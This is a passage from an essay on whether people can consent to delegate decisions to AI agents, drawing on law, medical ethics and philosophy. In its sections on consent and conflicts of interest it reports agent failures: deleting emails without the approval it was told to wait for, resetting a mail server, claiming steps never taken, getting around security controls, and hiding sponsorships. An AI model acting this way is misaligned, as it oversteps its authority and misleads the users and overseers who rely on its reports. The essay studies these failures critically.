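Some critics ask why anyone willing to do all this wouldn't just write a directive. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one, and they cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead improves care at the end of life. But a P4-assisted will also requires people to plan ahead. The best reason to hope more people would make one is that talking to an unhurried interviewer may be easier than filling in a form. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020)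 describes a more modest tool that would provide some of the same benefit. The AI picks the questions that matter most for a particular patient, and doctors see only her answers.

### When the patient has changed

A model trained on the woman's emails reflects who she was when she wrote them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes stayed stable, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. With dementia, her wishes may change after she has lost the capacity to revise her directive.

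The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). She jumped around in the mystery novels she read, painted much the same picture every day and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's.

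Dworkin thought giving Margo the treatment would violate her autonomy. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life as a whole goes well by her own standards. Margo still had experiential interests, but she could no longer form a view about her critical interests, so he thought her earlier view should stand. He granted that there might be other good reasons to treat her.

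Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that Margo may have known little about dementia when she signed, and could no longer correct any mistake. She added that many people live day to day, without an overall view of how their lives should end. If dementia had changed Margo enough, it was unclear why the earlier person should have such power over the later one. Dresser thought society had good reason to protect a patient who plainly enjoyed her life, whatever she had once written.

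Some laws partly support Dresser's view. An English advance decision becomes invalid if the patient has done something clearly inconsistent with it. A 1989 American model law on living wills lets patients revoke them regardless of their mental condition.

Even a perfect P4 couldn't settle this dispute, because Dworkin and Dresser agree about what Margo had wanted. But the dispute affects how far anyone should follow a P4. Dworkin's argument from autonomy relies on a decision Margo actually made, and a P4 can show only that she would have made it if someone had asked. His argument from critical interests gives better support for using a P4, since old emails may reveal how she wanted her life to go. Dresser would give either kind of evidence much less weight while Margo was happy.

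A prediction is therefore more useful after the stroke than in Margo's situation. A woman in a deep coma expresses no present wishes for her old ones to override. If she instead has advanced dementia but still hums along to the radio, and she catches pneumonia, a predicted refusal is a poor reason to withhold antibiotics that would probably cure her. If she wants to refuse them in that condition, she should make that decision herself, in writing, while she still has capacity.

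## When is consent to delegation informed and free?

A capable adult's consent to delegate to an AI agent can still be defective. She may not know what the agent tends to do, or that it also serves a company with other interests. She may have agreed only because she had come to trust a chatbot's judgment over her own. The law has rules for each of these problems when they arise between people, but those rules only partly fit AI.

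If the 40-year-old night worker's consent to having an agent buy her detergent were defective, the defect would lie in what she knew when she delegated the job or in how someone got her to do it.

### What consent changes

Consent changes what other people may do. A plumber who walks into a woman's kitchen uninvited is trespassing, but he isn't if she has let him in to fix the sink. Her consent also has a scope, so it doesn't allow him to read the letters on the table.

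In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a Minnesota patient had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on it instead. Although he meant well and operated skillfully, the state's supreme court held that she could sue him for battery because she had agreed only to surgery on her right ear.

Like surgeons, AI agents often discover partway through a task that something the person didn't agree to seems better. An agent sent to buy detergent may find that a yearly subscription is cheaper. The user may be pleased with the subscription, but that doesn't show she agreed to it. If her permission covered whatever turned out to be sensible, it would have almost no limits.

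A user's mistake about the scope of what she is delegating, such as thinking that an AI agent will only suggest products and not buy them, can make her consent morally invalid, although contract law may still require her to pay.

### What a user has to know

No one, not even the developer, can list in advance everything an AI agent will do, so if informed consent required such a list, no one could give it. Medicine has a more workable standard, which is that doctors must disclose material risks. The UK Supreme Court adopted it in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), where a doctor hadn't told a diabetic woman about a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this patient would.

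By that standard, a user should know what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, roughly how often it makes them, and whether she can undo them, but she needn't foresee each one. Some of these mistakes are strange. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes one agent that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email, and another that said it had deleted some names that were still in its working memory. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that in February 2026, a security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them anyway. An ordinary user can hardly be expected to foresee such a mistake if it can happen to someone whose job is AI security.

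Asking the agent doesn't reliably give people the information they need for informed consent. A contractor can usually estimate the price of a renovation, but Cheong and colleagues cite research in which a model's computing use varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same coding task, and models underestimated their own use. An agent's explanation of its reasoning may also differ from how it reached its answer.

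The company has to provide the information because it can see how the agent performs across many users, while each user sees only her own orders. She learns almost nothing from a warning like "Our AI can make mistakes." It would help her much more to read that the agent buys the wrong item in, say, one order out of 50, and that she can return most of those items.

### A study of what goes wrong

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) studies "delegation failures", cases in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want. The researchers collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read some posts themselves to draw up a list of failures, used a language model to look for kinds they had missed, and then had the model classify every post. It found 6,623 failures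 in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 kinds and seven groups.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without getting anywhere |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports a step it never took |
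| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | The agent does something hard to reverse without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | The agent sounds surer than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | The agent marks a complaint as resolved before the customer confirms it |

People post about what annoys or alarms them, so these shares don't show how common each failure is. The researchers therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios about five kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced them, and rated how serious and noticeable they were.

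Before reading the scenarios, the users tried to recall an AI failure they had experienced. Only 36 of them described a specific one, and together they named 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. No one mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it. A user who says she knows what can go wrong may therefore be leaving out many kinds of failure, including some she has experienced.

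Users generally thought the failures they rated as more serious were harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They rated getting around a security control among the worst failures on both measures. This matters for consent because people often learn whether to trust a human assistant through a month's trial. After a month with an AI agent, the woman would know that it sometimes picks the wrong brand, but she might not know that it had told her something false about what it did.

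The study has limits. Most of the posts were about writing software, the people surveyed used agents heavily, and only 14 to 17 of them rated each kind of failure. Some may have rated a failure as serious because it would be hard to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. Perhaps they had learned how to deal with it, but people who had very bad experiences may also have stopped using agents and so never joined the study.

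### One act, a category or a goal

The woman could approve each purchase. She could approve a category, such as groceries and cleaning products up to $80 a week. Or she could set a goal, such as keeping the apartment supplied, and leave the rest to the agent.

A user consents most clearly when she approves each purchase and reads what she is approving. But *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, points out that people delegate to avoid checking every step. It also warns that companies can ask for approval after the fact and then treat a bad outcome as the user's own decision.

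A user can easily give an agent a goal without specifying how to reach it. An agent told to "cut my heating bill" could compare tariffs, sign a two-year contract or turn the heating off in January. All three serve the goal, but the user would accept the first, might accept the second and would be furious about the third.

Delegating a category of purchases is usually the best compromise, because the person can picture what she is agreeing to without knowing each item. Shops can check the category too. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, explains that Europe's planned digital identity wallets could carry a certificate showing that an agent may spend up to €100 for a particular person. Limiting a goal to a category also makes it much safer to delegate. An agent told to keep the apartment supplied can't do much harm if it can buy only groceries and has $80 to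 spend.

Decisions that are costly or hard to reverse need more specific consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require a user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in finance, but not before every action. Mittal and colleagues suggest a dry run, in which the agent shows the user the whole job before doing any of it. That would let the woman catch the two-year heating contract. A dry run helps only if the agent then does what it showed her, and departures from the expected plan or course of action made up 11.5% of the failures in Mittal and colleagues' study.

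### When the recipient has other loyalties

Suppose the woman asks her brother-in-law to choose and buy a used car for her, and a dealer offers him $300 for each customer he brings in. As her agent he owes her loyalty, so he can't take the money without her consent. Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency sets conditions for that consent. He must act in good faith, deal fairly with her, and tell her every material fact he knows or should know, unless she has made clear that she already knows the facts or doesn't wish to know them. Her consent must also cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of his work for her.

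A line in an app's terms that the company "may have commercial relationships with merchants" would probably fail this test. She can't learn from it which merchants pay the company, or whether their payments change what the agent buys. But the AI company has to meet the test only if it has agreed to be her agent, and companies avoid agreeing to that. Even a company that does agree can narrow these duties by contract, as *Agents Aren't Agents* notes. Some licensed trades have duties that no contract can remove, but most work AI agents do is outside those trades.

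Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that the developer of an AI agent is a hidden second principal, with extensive, lasting influence over what the agent does even while the agent appears to act only for the user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the term "shadow principal" to platforms and advertisers as well.

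According to Cheong and colleagues, this differs from ordinary bribery because the companies behind an AI agent shape how it makes choices. A car dealer can tempt the brother-in-law, but the brother-in-law still makes up his own mind. With an AI agent, one company trains the model, another may run it, and a third may add instructions that the user never sees. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended a sponsored product over a cheaper equivalent. Models also concealed the sponsorship, and they promoted payday loans when given hidden instructions to do so.

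Under section 8.06, an agent who acts for two principals in the same deal must tell each about the other, disclose the material facts to both and deal fairly with both. If Lee is right that the developer is a principal, this suggests that the same duties should apply to AI agents. Lee wants to adapt agency law along these lines. Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can meet an agent's duties at all, and would rather have statutes divide responsibility among the companies involved.

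Some developer instructions don't betray the user. Cheong and colleagues warn that an AI agent loyal only to its user would also help that user commit fraud. The woman has no good reason to object to a rule against fraud, but she does have reason to object to a rule that makes her pay $25 more for the same item. A company is tempted to hide that kind of rule.

Users can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models. Adding a request of about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the user's prompt removed the bias in all of them. The authors don't expect educating users to solve the problem when the sponsored products are harmful. The woman would also have to know about the bias to think of adding such a request. And once she has delegated the purchase, she may never see the recommendation.

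Ads make this more pressing. OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations. A user can see from a label that something is an ad, but not whether the advertiser also influenced the answer above it. She can't easily find out by asking again, because chatbots often name different products when asked the same question twice.

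Genasci Smith and colleagues say that no rule currently requires companies to disclose such conflicts in a standard way. They also think disclosure wouldn't be enough, because users often lack the time or skill to judge it and can't see the options the agent passed over. They want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with fields such as health care and finance. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would forbid agents to benefit their providers at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

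A clear disclosure seems good enough for detergent. People accept free newspapers full of ads, and the woman could reasonably accept a free agent that favors brands that pay. Her pension is different because a small bias could cost her thousands of dollars over 20 years, and she would have almost no chance of noticing it.

### Does undue influence fit a chatbot?

Someone can know all the relevant facts and still not choose freely, for example because of threats or undue influence. Svantesson's *Undue influence* describes people who trust someone so much that they no longer act freely when that person influences them. A contract made under undue influence is voidable. The American Restatement of contract law calls undue influence "unfair persuasion," according to RVCC's *Undue Influence*. In some relationships of trust, courts presume undue influence, and the stronger party must disprove it.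 Lawpath's *Undue Influence* mentions independent legal advice to the weaker party as relevant here.

The influence needn't be dishonest. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined an Anglican sisterhood and given it nearly all her property. Its rules required her to treat the superior's voice as the voice of God and forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The English Court of Appeal found no fraud, but held that she could have recovered what remained of her gifts if she had sued sooner after leaving.

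Suppose a man has asked a chatbot about everything for a year, including his diet and his divorce, and it persuades him to buy a $900 course. He may trust it as much as Allcard trusted her superior. But Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, and that AI is not sentient. His claim could still succeed if a court treated the chatbot's persuasion as the company's own, much as the Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's advice.

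His claim would then depend on who sold the course. If the chatbot's company sold it, the doctrine fits fairly well. If an unconnected seller did, American law generally protects that seller if they delivered the course in good faith and had no reason to know of the influence. If the chatbot instead persuaded him to send his brother an angry letter, he would have no contract to cancel.

It may also be hard to call the persuasion unfair. Unlike a domineering relative, a chatbot may just agree with what the man already half wants to do, so he might never feel any pressure.

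Boyle (2024), in *Undoing Undue Influence*, proposes that courts stop asking whether the victim was vulnerable, because the question makes their decisions too subjective. This would suit disputes about chatbots, since a user wouldn't have to prove that he was vulnerable, and the court could read exactly what the chatbot had told him. But vulnerability helps to separate undue influence from ordinary salesmanship. Without that test, more people might escape bargains they merely regret.

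Rida describes a different kind of dependence, which could arise where people can't realistically use a service without its AI assistant. A customer in that position may distrust the assistant completely and still have to let it act for her. European courts may treat this dependence as a form of duress.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) looked for signs that people were giving up their own judgment to a chatbot. The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, one AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest, from "none" to "severe," on three measures.

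- Reality distortion potential is the risk that the conversation gives the user false beliefs. In a severe case, the chatbot confirms that the government is plotting against him.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, for example by letting it decide whether her partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over actions or decisions that depend on personal values. Some users sent breakup messages that the chatbot had written word for word.

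Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot would have about 76,000 such cases among 100 million daily conversations. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Personal topics carried more risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one measure, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

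The researchers also looked for circumstances that might make these problems more likely. One was "authority projection," in which a user treats the AI as having authority over them. Most often the user cast it as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. This looks much like Allcard's relationship with her superior. Some of it was role-play, however, and a user who calls a chatbot "Master" for fun hasn't necessarily given up control over any decisions.

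In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the riskier ones, those with moderate or severe potential, got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell when users had acted on the chatbot's words and showed signs of regret, such as "it wasn't me." But they stayed above average when users had come to believe something false and acted on it. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of informed consent, since someone who has been misled doesn't know it. This pattern also creates a bad incentive for companies that train their models to earn high ratings.

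Sharma and colleagues stress that they mostly measured the potential for harm, not harm itself. They note that doctors have the same kind of potential, because patients depend on them for both information and treatment. The researchers found signs of actual harm involving false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%, but none involving value judgments. These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice. The grading was also rough. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale it could do so even if it often rated moderate cases as severe.

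The action measure also counts handing over personal decisions as a risk in itself, which limits its use as evidence about consent. A woman who knowingly lets a chatbot write all her dating messages could score as severe. Whether she consented freely depends on what she knew and why she did it, which one conversation may not reveal.

### May an adult simply choose to defer?

Some people would rather not decide, and they may be right. The night worker might sleep and eat better if software planned her meals. Adults defer to spouses, priests and personal trainers without anyone demanding proof that they thought it through. Questioning her choice only because she defers to a machine looks like paternalism. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and they allow that the high ratings might reflect a real wish to defer. They worry about deference without informed consent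 or adequate safeguards.

John Stuart Mill, who strongly opposed paternalism, made a similar exception in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, he should generally be free to cross. Telling the woman that her agent favors certain brands is like warning the man about the bridge, because she can still choose to use the agent.

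Most of the remedies discussed here restrict companies rather than users. A duty of loyalty would stop a company from secretly profiting at a user's expense, but it wouldn't stop the user from deferring to the company's assistant. The rules on undue influence would let a contented user keep the deal. Rida warns against "infantilizing the user" and would look instead at how companies design their assistants.

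Regretting a decision to delegate doesn't prove that the consent was defective, since people also regret letters they sent freely. If a woman says she knows that her AI shopping agent makes mistakes and favors some sellers, but would still rather sleep than shop, her consent is better informed than that of most people who accept their bank's terms.

The paternalism objection is weaker when a man has deferred to a chatbot for so long that he no longer trusts himself to disagree with it. He has the right to cancel what it sold him, but he is unlikely to use it while he still believes everything the chatbot says. Allcard didn't ask for her money back until years after she had left the sisterhood. Forbidding him to consult the chatbot would be a serious intrusion and might leave him with nobody to talk to. A rule that stops the company from selling him things through a chatbot he obeys would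 be easier to justify, whatever rules on dependence the company sets for itself.

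## Can a person hand over every decision, or give up the power to take them back?

A capable adult can let AI make almost any decision that another person could make for her, but she generally can't give up the power to take those decisions back. Courts rarely enforce a promise to give up that power, and Kant and Mill both thought such a promise void. She can still lose the power in practice if she forgets how to manage without AI.

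Suppose the night worker of 40 is so pleased with her shopping agent that she also lets AI choose her meals, her clothes, her investments and which friends to see at the weekend. After two years, she asks the company for a setting that would keep the AI in charge for life, even if she later changed her mind. Delegating this much may be unwise, but the permanent setting is more serious because it is meant to override her own later decisions.

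### Is it a failing to defer?

Immanuel Kant, in *An Answer to the Question: "What is Enlightenment?"* (1784), criticized people who could think for themselves but found it easier not to. He described someone who has a book to understand things for him, a pastor to be his conscience and a doctor to judge his diet, and who concludes, "I need not think, so long as I can pay." Kant blamed such people only if they lacked courage rather than understanding, so he wouldn't have blamed a woman with dementia. He also thought the habit got worse with time, because people who never try to think for themselves become unable to, and their guardians exaggerate the danger of trying.

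Taken literally, Kant's complaint asks too much. A man with diabetes who ignores his doctor's advice about food isn't more enlightened than one who follows it. The complaint makes more sense against someone who has stopped judging altogether, including judging which doctor to trust. Kant accepted that officers and taxpayers must often obey, provided they remain free to criticize their orders in public. By the same reasoning, the night worker could follow the AI's meal plan every evening and still ask whether it is any good.

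Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo), was more comfortable with deference. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of deeper preferences and values. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't is using this capacity. So is someone who decides after reflection that she wants the discipline of a monastery or an army, and Dworkin didn't think her less autonomous merely because others would then tell her what to do. On this view, the night worker can exercise her autonomy by deferring about dinner if she would rather give her attention to something else. She would lose it only if she could no longer ask whether the arrangement still suited her.

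Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, apply a similar idea to AI agents. They argue that a user who sends an agent to a website is exercising her autonomy through it, so a site that blocks the agent interferes with her. This holds only while the agent stays within the scope she has set and serves her purposes. They also say that AI agents, unlike a friend who borrows her password, get no private benefit, though the companies behind them may.

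### When it makes sense to follow an AI

Dworkin's account explains how deferring can be autonomous, but not when deferring is a good idea. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using arbitration as his model. Two people in a dispute ask a third to weigh their reasons. Once the arbitrator has ruled, they act on the ruling in place of those reasons and don't reopen the argument.

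Raz generalized this into the "normal justification thesis": one person normally has authority over another if the other would probably conform better to the reasons she already has by following his directives than by acting on her own judgment. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) paired this with an independence condition, which requires that conforming to reason on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself.

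An AI that invests better than the night worker could meet both conditions. She already has reasons to keep her costs low, spread her risks and avoid selling in a panic. If the AI does this better than she does, she will conform better to those reasons by following it. For most people, it also matters little whether they pick their own funds.

Raz's account implies that she should usually follow the AI even when she disagrees with it. Suppose that over several years she overrules 20 of its decisions to buy or not to buy. Each time, she is right only if the AI was wrong, so if the stakes are similar, overruling it leaves her better off only if it was wrong in more than 10 of the 20 cases. That is unlikely if the AI is the better investor and she has no special information.

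*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) rejects the same idea applied to beliefs, which it calls "AI Preemptionism." It argues that a reliable system's output should count as one reason among others, partly because users who stop weighing reasons lose the expertise needed to notice the system's mistakes. Raz's account leaves some room for this, since he pointed out that some mistakes are clear without being large. If someone adds up 30 numbers, only one of which contains a fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum. Similarly, the woman can object when the AI puts all her savings into one company, even if she can't judge the company. For investing, it seems sensible to overrule the AI only when its mistake is clear.

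She also has to know that the AI deserves to be followed. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticizes Raz for requiring that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. This requirement can be hard to meet in investing. Suppose the AI beats an index fund by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 10 points. After *n* years, the standard error of the average gap is 10/√*n*. She would need 100 years of results before the average was twice its standard error, the usual rough test for ruling out luck. She can much more easily find out that the AI charges little, holds many different shares and never sells in a panic, and those may be all the advantages she needs.

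### A husband and a religion

An AI that could find the woman a better husband than she could might meet Raz's first condition. But it would fail the independence condition if choosing her own husband matters more than getting the best one, as most people in her position would probably say it does. A husband also wants to know that his wife chose him. The condition still allows help. In many families, parents propose a match that their son or daughter can refuse, and an AI could do the same.

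Delegating the choice of a religion raises an additional problem. Nobody can check an AI's past answers about which religion is true, so a person could never learn that those answers were reliable. If she thought they were, the AI's answer would be evidence, much as a wise friend's opinion is. Otherwise, she could attend whichever church it named, but she would have little reason to believe what she heard there.

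People may apply the independence condition differently. Some religious traditions value obedience to a teacher, and their members may deny that deciding for oneself matters most in this area. People can also reasonably disagree about whether deciding for oneself matters most when choosing a career or a baby's name. Raz's test clarifies what they disagree about but doesn't resolve it.

### Can software have authority at all?

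Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the fact that you would do better by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for them to have authority over you. If the woman ignores excellent advice to sell her shares, she may be foolish, but she hasn't wronged anyone, and nobody is entitled to demand that she sell. Raz has stressed that meeting his normal justification thesis is not enough to give someone authority, but Darwall's point still applies to the woman. She can have every reason to follow the AI without owing it obedience, so she does nothing wrong when she stops.

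It is also doubtful whether software can do what Raz thought authorities do. In his view, an authority claims a right to direct people, and its directives express someone's view of what they should do. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) take two practical requirements from Raz. An authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to identify them without weighing all the reasons again. Rabanos and Spaić add that an authority must be able to issue directives at all. A chatbot can print a message as clear as "Sell today," but if, as they argue, it has no intentions, it is harder to say whether it has directed anyone to do anything.

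Rabanos and Spaić think law may not need an intention behind its creation, because systems like ChatGPT can produce legal texts. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire law that the city council had adopted. He had typed a 49-word prompt and kept ChatGPT's role secret because he thought the council would otherwise refuse even to vote on the proposal.

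The Brazilian case doesn't show that ChatGPT had authority, though, because the text it wrote bound nobody until the council adopted it. An investor can have good reason to trust an AI over her own judgment, as a sailor in fog does with a compass, but that doesn't give the AI authority over her.

### Giving up the power to stop

The woman can still stop following the AI whenever she likes, but the permanent setting would take that away. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill defended the rule that a contract to sell oneself into slavery is void, and his reasons bear directly on this setting. He argued that society usually leaves people's choices alone because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. A man who stays in a hard job he could leave provides more of this evidence every day, but a slave's staying is no evidence of what he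 wants, because he can't leave. By selling himself, he has also used his freedom to end all later use of it, and Mill concluded that a person can't be "free not to be free."

Under this argument, the night worker can delegate a great deal, because each day she keeps the AI running is new evidence that she wants it. Once she chose the permanent setting, her continued use would no longer be evidence of that. Mill went further and doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should deny people all liberty to withdraw. He added that someone who encourages others to build their plans on her promise takes on moral duties toward them. An AI company relies on its user's promise less than a husband who may have built his life around his wife's, because the company has at most counted on a subscription fee.

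The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought people had more power over their own lives than Mill allowed. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he compared this power to a state's sovereignty over its territory. If a person is sovereign over her own life, others can't cancel her fully voluntary choice merely because she will lose future freedom. Feinberg had earlier imagined a man who agrees to become a slave for a million dollars, paid in advance to someone he loves or a cause he believes in. The man's choice might be voluntary, and even admirable. But Feinberg doubted that courts could reliably tell him from someone who was desperate or deceived. Since testing would be expensive and a mistake would be terrible, he thought the state could refuse to enforce any such contract.

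Feinberg's practical doubt seems enough to rule out the permanent setting for AI, even if one accepts his principle. A tap on a screen is poor evidence of a fully voluntary choice about the rest of one's life, and the user can't know how the software will behave after ten years of updates. Permanence would benefit the company by preventing her from leaving, but she would gain little from it, because an arrangement she could cancel would serve her just as well for as long as she wanted it.

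### Tied to the mast

Someone who distrusts her later choices has a reason to limit her power to change her mind. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs them to free him. Gerald Dworkin used this story to show that people can promote their autonomy by restricting their freedom.

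Psychiatry has its own version, called a Ulysses contract. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder knows that when she is manic she feels wonderful, refuses treatment and spends her savings. While well, she signs a document asking doctors to treat her during the next episode even if she objects. Unlike an ordinary advance directive, which applies when a patient can't say what she wants, this document has to override her refusal at the time.

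That is why the law limits such contracts. Most legal systems will follow her refusal if she still has capacity when she refuses, so the document matters only once someone has found that she lacks capacity. People in the early stages of mania can often still explain their choices well, which makes that finding difficult at the time when she wanted help. She may also have changed her mind for good reasons, such as a drug's side effects. Forcing treatment on someone who is resisting can also frighten and harm them. Washington State lets people make a mental health directive that they can't revoke while incapacitated, but caps the hospital stay they can agree to in it at 14 days.

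The law and industry can accept self-binding when less is at risk, as they do with gambling. In Britain, people can use GAMSTOP to bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and can't cancel early. An AI agent could offer something similar. A man might tell his agent to refuse any bet over $20 until the end of the month, even if he later asks it to allow one.

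Unlike the night worker's permanent setting, this arrangement covers one kind of purchase and ends. It also stops him from doing something he has decided against, without letting anyone else choose for him. Even Kant, who thought nobody could renounce enlightenment altogether, allowed a person to postpone it for a limited time. If a month seems too long, a delay of a day or two would block most impulsive decisions and still let him make a considered one.

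### Why agency stays revocable

American agency law leads to much the same result as Mill's argument, without relying on a claim about freedom. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal can revoke an agent's authority even if she agreed with the agent not to. She may have to pay damages for breaking the agreement, but the agent has to stop. Agency rests on the principal's consent, so an agent who carried on after she withdrew it would be using her name and money against her will.

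The main exception is a power given as security. Someone who borrows money to buy a van may give the lender the power to sell it if the payments stop. That power would be worthless if the borrower could revoke it on the day she missed a payment. The lender holds the power to protect itself, so this isn't agency in the ordinary sense, though it looks like an agent's authority.

The US Supreme Court dealt with such a power in *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823). Rousmanier had borrowed money from Hunt and authorized Hunt to sell Rousmanier's interest in two ships if the loan wasn't repaid. Rousmanier died still in debt. Chief Justice Marshall accepted that Rousmanier couldn't have revoked the power while alive, but held that it ended with his death, because Hunt had only a power to sell and no interest of his own in the ships. The Restatement has since dropped this distinction, and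 under it a power given as security generally survives its maker's death.

An AI company that called its software's access to a user's account "irrevocable" probably could not rely on this exception. The power has to protect a property right or secure a debt or other duty, and a company that only hopes to earn commission from future purchases has no such right or duty to protect. A lender's AI that collects loan payments might qualify, but it would be serving the lender, not making decisions for the user.

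If the AI is legally a tool, section 3.10 doesn't apply to it directly, but the user should be in much the same position. Her contract might require her to pay for the rest of the year, but a court is very unlikely to order her to keep letting software make her decisions. US federal rules also let consumers stop a recurring electronic payment by telling their bank at least three business days ahead.

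### A right that becomes hard to use

After ten years with the AI, the night worker can still switch it off, and she has the same legal right to revoke its authority as on the first day. But using that right has become much harder. She may not know which company insures her apartment, when the policy ends, what she usually pays for heating or how to compare two pension funds.

There is some evidence that skills can fade quickly. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the clinics began using AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors were also experienced specialists, whereas someone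 who starts using an AI at 18 may never learn the skill.

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) describes "capacity dissolution", in which people lose the ability to explain, challenge or refuse the work that AI does for them. Yao notes that most people can no longer grind grain or navigate by the stars, but losing a skill isn't always a loss of control. Capacity dissolution, Yao argues, doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. Even if software performed every task perfectly once someone had set the goal, people would still have to decide whether the goal was right and what to do if they came to regret it. Yao warns that the loss is hard to notice because the early signs look like improvements, such as better essays and faster decisions.

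His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how often this happens. But it helps identify which skills the night worker needs to keep. She should be able to read a statement, say what she is saving for and notice when the two don't match, but she needn't be able to choose shares. She also needn't be able to do the AI's work herself, as long as she can pass it to her brother, an accountant or another company's software within a reasonable time. A current list of her accounts, contracts and regular payments, in a form that others can use, would help her do that more than a course in household finance.

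She could also run her own affairs for one week a year, as practice. Mill thought people should often do things for themselves, even when officials would do them better, because doing so exercises their judgment. That is a good reason to keep some decisions, but not all of them. A woman who works nights can let software order her detergent and still exercise her judgment on decisions that interest her more.

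### Can a people give up its power to govern itself?

A whole people could in theory do what the night worker asked to do, by letting an AI govern them and giving up the right to remove it. Thomas Hobbes would not have objected in principle to transferring power permanently. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that subjects who have set up a sovereign can't lawfully replace it without its permission.

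John Locke disagreed, arguing in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can give away more power than he has. Since people have no right to destroy themselves, they can't give a ruler absolute power over their lives. Locke saw government as power held in trust, which the people can take back if the government betrays that trust. He also argued that a legislature can't transfer its power, because the people had authorized it "to make laws, and not to make legislators." A parliament would break this rule if it let an AI issue binding laws on its own, but arguably not if it voted on laws an AI had drafted, as Porto Alegre's council unknowingly did.

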